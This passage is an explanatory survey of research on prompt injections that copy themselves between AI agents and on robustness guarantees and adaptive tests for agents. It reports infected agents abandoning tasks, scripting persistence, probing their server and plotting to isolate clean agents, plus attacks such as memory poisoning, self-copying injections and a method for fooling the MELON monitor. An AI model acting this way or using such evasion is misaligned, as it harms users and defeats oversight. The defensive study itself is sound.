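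The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI over humans. Another language model had developed the wording by altering prompts over several generations and keeping those that spread best. The harmless ideas spread on almost every model. The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their work and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. In one of 20 runs, they also probed the server they were running on.

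An experiment with six agents can show that such spread is possible, but not how far it would go in a larger group. The first agent did much of the infecting itself when it could message all five others, but few agents adopted the idea when it could reach only one, which then had to infect the rest. The first arrangement therefore mainly measures how persuasive one agent is, whereas a large outbreak needs newly infected agents to be persuasive too. Agents in the same run also influence one another, so 20 runs with five clean agents each give 20 independent results, not 100. An outsider who can only send an email also has much less control over the first agent than researchers who write its system prompt.

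Papadopoulos and colleagues measured onward spread with a chain of meetings between agents. An infected agent exchanges messages with a clean one. The software then erases the conversation but keeps the agents' files, and the newly infected agent meets another clean one. If each meeting passes on the attack with probability p, the attack grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In the spread equation, β/γ corresponds to p times the number of agents that an infected agent meets before it recovers.

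The planted ideas often changed as they passed from agent to agent. For example, a call for American dominance turned into a note about depending on Linux and a common type of processor. The altered versions spread just as well, so an attacker may lose control of the content after starting the spread. The ideas changed less when the wording required exact copies.

The team also tested four instructions to act: create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark files whenever the agent saves code, delete a user's files, and run a program from an unknown source. How well these spread depended on where the agent saved them:

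| Where the infected agent saved the instruction | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Infected agent failed to pass it on | Next agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file that the software loads into the system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

By the 1/p rule, the attack grows if each agent in the first row meets at least two clean agents; in the second row, each must meet about six. Agents often overlooked the attacker's text in the next session when it was saved outside their standing instructions. Preventing agents from editing those instructions might therefore slow an outbreak considerably, even if they still save the text elsewhere.

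More capable models were not always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the planted instruction from its own files and warned the other agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a coding task spread the attack less, mostly because the task distracted them.

The best defence was one paragraph in the agents' standing instructions warning about self-spreading patterns of thought. It stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers evolved new wording against it. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to delete the instruction, so the warning lowers β and raises γ in the spread equation. By contrast, the warnings tested in *Zombie Agents* gave a single agent's memory little protection. One possible reason is that Papadopoulos and colleagues deliberately used ordinary persuasion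 rather than advanced injection techniques, so their result may not hold against a more skilled attacker.

### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes an attack that spreads through documents users share. Each assistant works for one person, has a private memory, and never communicates with the other assistants. Alice's assistant reads a poisoned report and saves its instruction to memory. When Alice later asks for a handover document, the assistant includes the instruction, and Bob's assistant reads it when Bob asks for a summary of the document.

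Assistants paraphrase what they store, so the planted instruction degrades with each copy. In the main experiments, the attacker therefore runs a web service. The planted text instructs each assistant to send it every new document before sharing the document, and the service returns the document with a fresh copy of the attack. The attacker also received documents from 96 to 100 per cent of infected assistants.

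The team wrote a separate attack for each model, using 12 simulated groups of people and their assistants, and then tested it unchanged on 36 new groups with new goals. The goals ranged from a preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. Each group had 3 to 12 assistants, and one of them received a single poisoned document. A hop is one successful infection along a chain, starting with the assistant that reads the original document:

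| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Estimated chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for simulations that ended while the attack was still spreading, which happened in 65 of the 69 DeepSeek runs in that calculation. With Luna, about half of the surviving chains ended every two hops.

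An assistant that read an infected document usually adopted the goal, 69 per cent of the time with Luna and every time with DeepSeek. But infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote, so only 18 to 55 per cent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, depending on the model.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistants do the replicating and the web service only cleans up their copies. This is an accurate account of how the attack works, since an assistant has to retain the goal and write it into a new document before it contacts the service. But the service still matters a great deal for defense, because if the company lets assistants contact only approved sites, or someone takes the service offline, the attack has to rely on copies that get worse at every hop.

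Another defence checks text before it enters memory. An existing classifier that looks for instructions from anyone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions (17 per cent). The attack was not designed to evade the classifier, so this test doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an adaptive attacker.

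### Where even mixing fails

The spread equation assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The document study also tested larger groups, running each model on three simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents. The attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants with Luna and at least 90 per cent with GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average.

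Infected assistants varied widely around these averages. Fifty-three per cent infected no others, and the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run.

An attack can spread even when the average number of contacts seems too low to sustain it, if some assistants have many more contacts than others. Suppose 90 assistants exchange documents with 2 others each, and 10 exchange documents with 22 each. The average is 4 contacts, so if each contact passes on the attack with probability 0.15, an assistant with the average number of contacts infects 0.6 others, too few to keep the attack going. But the attack is more likely to reach the well-connected assistants, because they can catch it from more contacts. If contacts are otherwise random, an assistant reached through a contact has 13 contacts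 on average. One of these is the assistant that infected it, so it infects 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 others and the attack grows. Protecting only the 10 well-connected assistants would reduce this figure to below 0.1.

Documents also violate the equation's assumption about recovery. In one DeepSeek run, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, including those its readers passed on. An assistant whose owner clears its memory can catch the attack again from the next infected file. A chain of infections could also stall for more than 20 steps and then resume when someone opened an old document. A model of this kind of spread needs a second variable for the number of infected documents in circulation, with its own removal rate.

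The equation also predicts that infections grow exponentially at first, but in the 30-assistant runs they rose roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps. This was because an assistant could catch the attack only when its user happened to ask for an infected document.

### Self-copying injections in OpenAI's tests

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its own output. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trains against defending models, had found them in June. In one example from *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), an agent answering an email quoted the whole message in its reply, including the hidden instruction. In another, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A third attack led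 an agent through a series of Slack messages until it reposted the injection.

OpenAI's post, as quoted in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, explains that the attacker had the explicit extra objective of making the victim repeat the injection where others could read it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says that these injections "emerged" during training, which could wrongly suggest that they appeared by accident. The result shows that a capable attacker can find such text when it searches for it.

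As Cross points out, OpenAI's examples also show only one agent making a copy, not a second agent adopting it. Transmission in the spread equation requires both steps, so the examples give no estimate of β. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. It has since added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals to expose future models to such attacks during training.

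### Authority that no one granted

An attack's spread matters most when agents have different powers. Suppose the company's mail agent reads suppliers' emails but can't make payments. A separate payment agent reads only internal messages and trusts the mail agent. If a supplier's email makes the mail agent request a payment and the payment agent complies, the supplier can in effect pay itself.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Checking permissions doesn't prevent this, because the mail agent is allowed to send messages and the payment agent is allowed to pay. The attacker gains the combined power of every agent that acts, directly or through others, on what the first agent writes. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly point out that outsiders can reach only a few members of a coding team, and that the members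 deeper inside may have more power and responsibility.

If a company asks a second agent to confirm each payment, the check adds less protection when both agents run on the same model and read the same text, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. If each agent wrongly accepts 3 per cent of malicious requests, both would accept only 0.09 per cent with independent mistakes, but the full 3 per cent in the worst case. Majority votes are also risky once an attack has spread. In the six-agent coding team, infected Gemini agents often discussed converting or isolating members that had not joined them.

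A safer rule is to give each request no more authority than its least trusted source. The provenance labels that Das and colleagues tested apply this rule within one agent's memory. Between agents, the labels would have to stay attached to every message and file, including files that pass from one company to another. A person would also have to approve many ordinary payments, because most genuine invoices come from outsiders too.

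Another option, which Cross recommends, is to let agents pass one another only structured data. The mail agent could send an invoice number, an amount and a supplier's identity, but no free text that could carry an instruction. A false amount would still get through, but the attack could no longer copy itself.

Lists of attacks on multi-agent systems don't always capture this accumulation of power. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), for instance, groups attacks by whether they enter through the prompt, the environment or the agents themselves. It tests ten models on 300 attack cases of six types, including colluding agents and instructions hidden in tool results. A system can fail any of these tests without any victim passing the attack on, so the failure rate doesn't show whether an attack would spread or what powers it would gain as it did.

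### How serious is the risk now?

In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other content succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of attempts against the three GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Luna model had the lowest rate. If an infected agent also had a 2.94 per cent chance of passing an attack to each uninfected agent it interacted with, it would have to interact with more than 34 of them, on average, for the number of infected agents to grow.

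Yet in the document study, Luna adopted the planted goal 69 per cent of the time when it read an infected document. OpenAI's figure is an average over many attacks, while the document study used a single text chosen because it had worked on Luna in development. Nothing screened what entered the memory of the study's assistants. The most effective text matters more than the average one in an attack that spreads, because the victims copy it.

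Finding that text took an expensive search of 4,002 trial jobs against Luna. The team stopped a search against another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the attack had reached a second assistant in only about a fifth of runs. *Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that stronger models will make such attacks more expensive to find but not impossible. Two searches, one of them unfinished, are weak evidence for that, although Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage.

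Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". They also tried to spread their instructions through a simulated Moltbook, a social network for agents, and failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the attack. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after adding ordinary malware that overwrote the agent's standing instructions. On the real Moltbook, they identified several attempts but found no evidence that any had spread very successfully. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours, but that count of attempts doesn't show how many agents were infected.

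Neither study tested a large population of agents with different models, owners and safeguards. The document study's assistants ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that by default doesn't screen what an agent saves and lets it contact any public website. Commercial assistants such as Meta's Muse also combine memory, access to files and connections to outside services, but the study did not test their safeguards.

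## What robustness tests and proofs can show

Claims about an agent's safeguards usually rest on a success rate, but a high rate per step can mean a low rate over a whole task. If an agent acts safely at each step with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, it completes 100 steps without an unsafe action with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would have to act unsafely in only about one step in 10,000.

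If steps are not independent, the share of safe episodes can be anywhere from 0 to 99 per cent. Suppose a car drives unsafely only in fog, and fog covers one whole journey in a hundred. Then 99 per cent of steps are safe, and so are 99 per cent of journeys. But a payment agent might handle 99 steps perfectly and always fail at the last one, when it sends the money. Its average over steps is also 99 per cent, yet no episode is safe. An attacker looks for such a step to lower the share of safe episodes. Counting unsafe steps can also overstate the risk, because not every unsafe step does harm. A tester therefore learns more from the results of whole episodes than from an average over steps.

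### Why a proof for one input does not carry over

Randomised smoothing is a common way to prove that an image classifier withstands small changes. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and returns the model's most frequent answer. A slightly altered image plus noise looks much like the original plus noise, so the answers can't change much. If an answer has probability p on the original, then after any change of ℓ₂ size B it has probability at least

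Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With p = 0.9, this is 78 per cent if B is half of σ, 61 per cent if B equals σ, and 24 per cent if B is twice σ. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Here they are two bell curves of the same shape with different centres.

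An attacker can choose changes to an agent's observations one at a time. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the next change. The attacked sequence is then no longer the clean sequence shifted by a fixed amount, so the proof for a single image fails.

A defender could instead prove that each action stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues did in their SA-MDP work. But if even one action in the episode might change, such a proof gives no useful bound on the return.

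### A guarantee for the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the return directly. Their agent adds fresh noise to every observation before acting on it. The attacker may respond to everything that has happened so far and may divide the budget between steps in any way, as long as

√(Σₜ ‖δₜ‖²) ≤ B

If the unattacked agent reaches a given return with probability p, the attacked agent reaches it with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). The formula is the same as for a single image, but B must now cover the perturbations across the whole episode.

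The proof needs an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which reduces every possible attacker to a very simple one:

1. An attacker who chooses changes at random does no better than the best attacker who doesn't.
2. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the worst case depends on the size of a change and not on its direction. Working backwards from the last step, the proof can therefore merge each change into the one before it.
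3. This leaves an attacker who spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation, which again gives two bell curves with different centres.

Kumar and colleagues show that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions by constructing a one-step game in which an attacker does exactly that much damage. In real environments, the formula may be far too pessimistic. The team tested CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole, and a version of Pong that ends at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps. In both, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average return was higher than what an undefended agent earned under attack. In a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals, the guarantee was useless.

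The formula covers environments where one early change ruins everything that follows, whereas each round of Pong is almost a fresh start. An attacker who perturbs each of 21 rounds by 0.5σ needs a total budget of 0.5σ × √21, or about 2.3σ. For p = 0.9, the guarantee then drops from 78 to 16 per cent, although the interference in each round is no greater.

The team's own attack on smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantee allows. Either the guarantee is loose in these games or the attack was weak, and the experiments can't show which.

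### Limits at every step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, consider an attacker who can change every observation by up to ε. Over H steps this amounts to a total budget of ε√H, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. One version compares percentiles of the return for an agent that adds noise to its observations. The median return under attack is at least as high as the unattacked agent's return at percentile

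p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ)

If ε is a tenth of σ, p′ is the 16th percentile for 100-step episodes and about the 2nd for 400-step episodes. At 1,000 steps, the result guarantees only that the median attacked episode is no worse than roughly the worst of 1,300 unattacked ones. The proof assumes the attacker's changes are fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same percentile for an attacker who adapts.

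Another method in the paper searches through the actions an attacker could make the agent take. For each state, it calculates how large a change would have to be before the agent might switch to its second-best action, its third-best, and so on. It then follows every sequence of actions the attacker might be able to cause and reports the lowest return. This works only in deterministic environments, and the number of sequences grows quickly. If an attacker can force either of two actions at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences.

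Wu and colleagues applied these methods to agents trained in nine different ways. No training method was best in every game. RadialRL had the strongest guarantees in the road-crossing game Freeway, and a method based on the SA-MDP had the strongest in Pong. Some agents did equally well under actual attacks but had very different guarantees, so running the attacks alone would not have revealed the difference.

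### Outvoting a minority of false messages

A limit on the size of each change is of little use when an attacker can replace a whole message. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how many messages the attacker can change. In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages, and the attacker may rewrite any C of them at every step, where C must be less than half the total (C < (N − 1)/2).

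During training, each agent learns to act on k randomly chosen messages. Once deployed, it computes an action for every set of k messages and takes the most common one, or the median if actions are numbers such as steering angles. The defence works if the sets without a false message outnumber the rest.

In a team of ten, each robot receives nine messages. If each vote uses one message (k = 1), four false messages still leave a majority of five honest votes. If each vote uses a pair of messages (k = 2), there are 36 votes. Two false messages leave 21 honest votes, which is still a majority, but three leave only 15. With a larger k, the robot therefore has more information for each vote but can tolerate fewer false messages. The honest votes also have to agree, because false votes can decide the result when honest votes are split.

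The guarantee covers the immediate action and the long-term reward, and holds for any false content the attacker sends. But it depends on honest messages containing overlapping information. If only one robot can see a cyclist, its warning may be outvoted even without an attack. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who controls all nine messages a robot receives.

### Training against an attacker that learns

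Many defences have no proof and rely on adversarial training, in which the agent practises under attack. The aim is a policy that does well against the worst permitted attacker:

maximise over π the minimum over ν of E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ]

Here ν is the attacker's rule for choosing false observations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the 2021 paper that trains an agent and an attacker in alternation, approximates this in a loop:

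1. Freeze the agent and train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent to earn a high return despite it.
3. Repeat with the improved agent.

Because the agent is frozen in the first step, the attacker can learn to plan over the whole episode.

Adversarial training often gives only narrow robustness. In Go, a program that had been through nine rounds of it beat nearly all its earlier attackers but lost to a new one. Language model defences that train on a fixed collection of attacks have done worse. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested three of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2 per cent of the prompt injections in a standard test set, but a new attack designed against it succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that training gives meaningful robustness only if the attacks keep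 improving during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences in all, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Some of the defences target prompt injections. Others target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. The team's automated attacks propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. These are results for some of the defences against prompt injection:

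| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

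A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the defences in the first two rows. Such a set contains texts that worked on earlier systems, so a defence can do well against it by blocking those texts and little else. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for attacks drawn from the same source is below 1 per cent, but that limit doesn't cover attacks from other sources, which an attacker can use.

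Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker evade it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON concludes that the untrusted text caused it. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that tells the agent to behave normally in the second run, so that the tool calls don't match.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, in the attacks on filters, the filter's own confidence scores, so the results don't show how hard these defences are to break in practice. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69 per cent.

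### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. The attacker wrote one piece of text, such as an email or a code comment, that the agent would read during a task. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user.

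Every model sometimes failed. Attempts succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But because contestants could keep trying, they broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

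The competition also shows that the result of a robustness test depends on where its attacks come from. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Those that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, worked on Opus. A developer who tested a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

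The contestants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Few real attackers would know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, but this bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the contestants. The organisers have since repeated the contest with newer models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further challenge in which the targets were agents running with the software that surrounds them in actual use.

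### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red on roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker can alter one tool result or a few unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message, and it can try drafts on the victim a limited number of times, often with access to the probabilities the victim assigns to its words. Each round of training then works as follows:

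1. The software picks a task, a victim, a place for the injection and a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red tests and revises its text, then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any text that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The victim continues its task with the injection in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the victim earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.

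OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many victims because early versions, trained against only one, settled on a narrow set of tricks. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios in a copy of the competition, compared with 13 per cent for people. It also practised on a simulation of a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. The paper *GPT-Red* cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that the model doesn't consider.

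OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. How robust GPT-5.6 looks depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Recorded human attacks from the competition | None |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in a message to the model | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | From 11% to nearly half |

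(Errors in grading account for some of the failures in the last row.)

The figure of under 4 per cent comes from an attacker that could query GPT-5.6 but had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The history of Go defences suggests the harder test of training a new attacker against the finished model. Few outsiders could afford to do that on GPT-Red's scale. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) also notes that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often transfer poorly between victims, and proposes a cheaper search.

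OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, images and jailbreaks. The competition allowed only one turn. Results from both therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who changes approach after reading the agent's reply, or who plants harmless-looking text for use in a later session.

### What each result covers

The proofs and tests apply to different attackers, and none of the tests of language-model agents described here involves more than one victim at a time:

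| Result | Attacker | Budget | Horizon | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Anyone who alters observations, including adaptively | Total ℓ₂ size B | A whole episode, if B covers all of it | One victim |
| Percentile guarantee | Anyone who alters observations | Size ε at every step | H steps, weakening with √H | One victim |
| Search over action sequences | Anyone who alters observations | Size ε at every step | H steps in a deterministic environment | One victim |
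| Message voting | Anyone who rewrites messages | Fewer than half of those each agent receives | A whole episode | A team of N |
| Training against a learned attacker | No guarantee; best evidence for attackers like those in training | As in training | Usually a whole episode | As in training |
| Attacks by Nasr and colleagues | People and programs that adapt to the defence | Injected text or a harmful request, with ample computing power | Mostly one task | One victim |
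| Injection competition | People who know the conversation and the target action | One piece of text, with repeated attempts | One turn | One victim |
| GPT-Red | One trained model that can query the victim | One tool result or a few files | Mostly one turn | One victim |

Separate guarantees against two attacks don't guarantee robustness when the attacks are combined. A team of robots could use policy smoothing to protect its observations and message voting to protect its communication, but an attacker might alter a robot's camera image and the messages it receives in the same episode. Each defense's proof assumes that the other input is genuine, so neither proof covers an attack on both.
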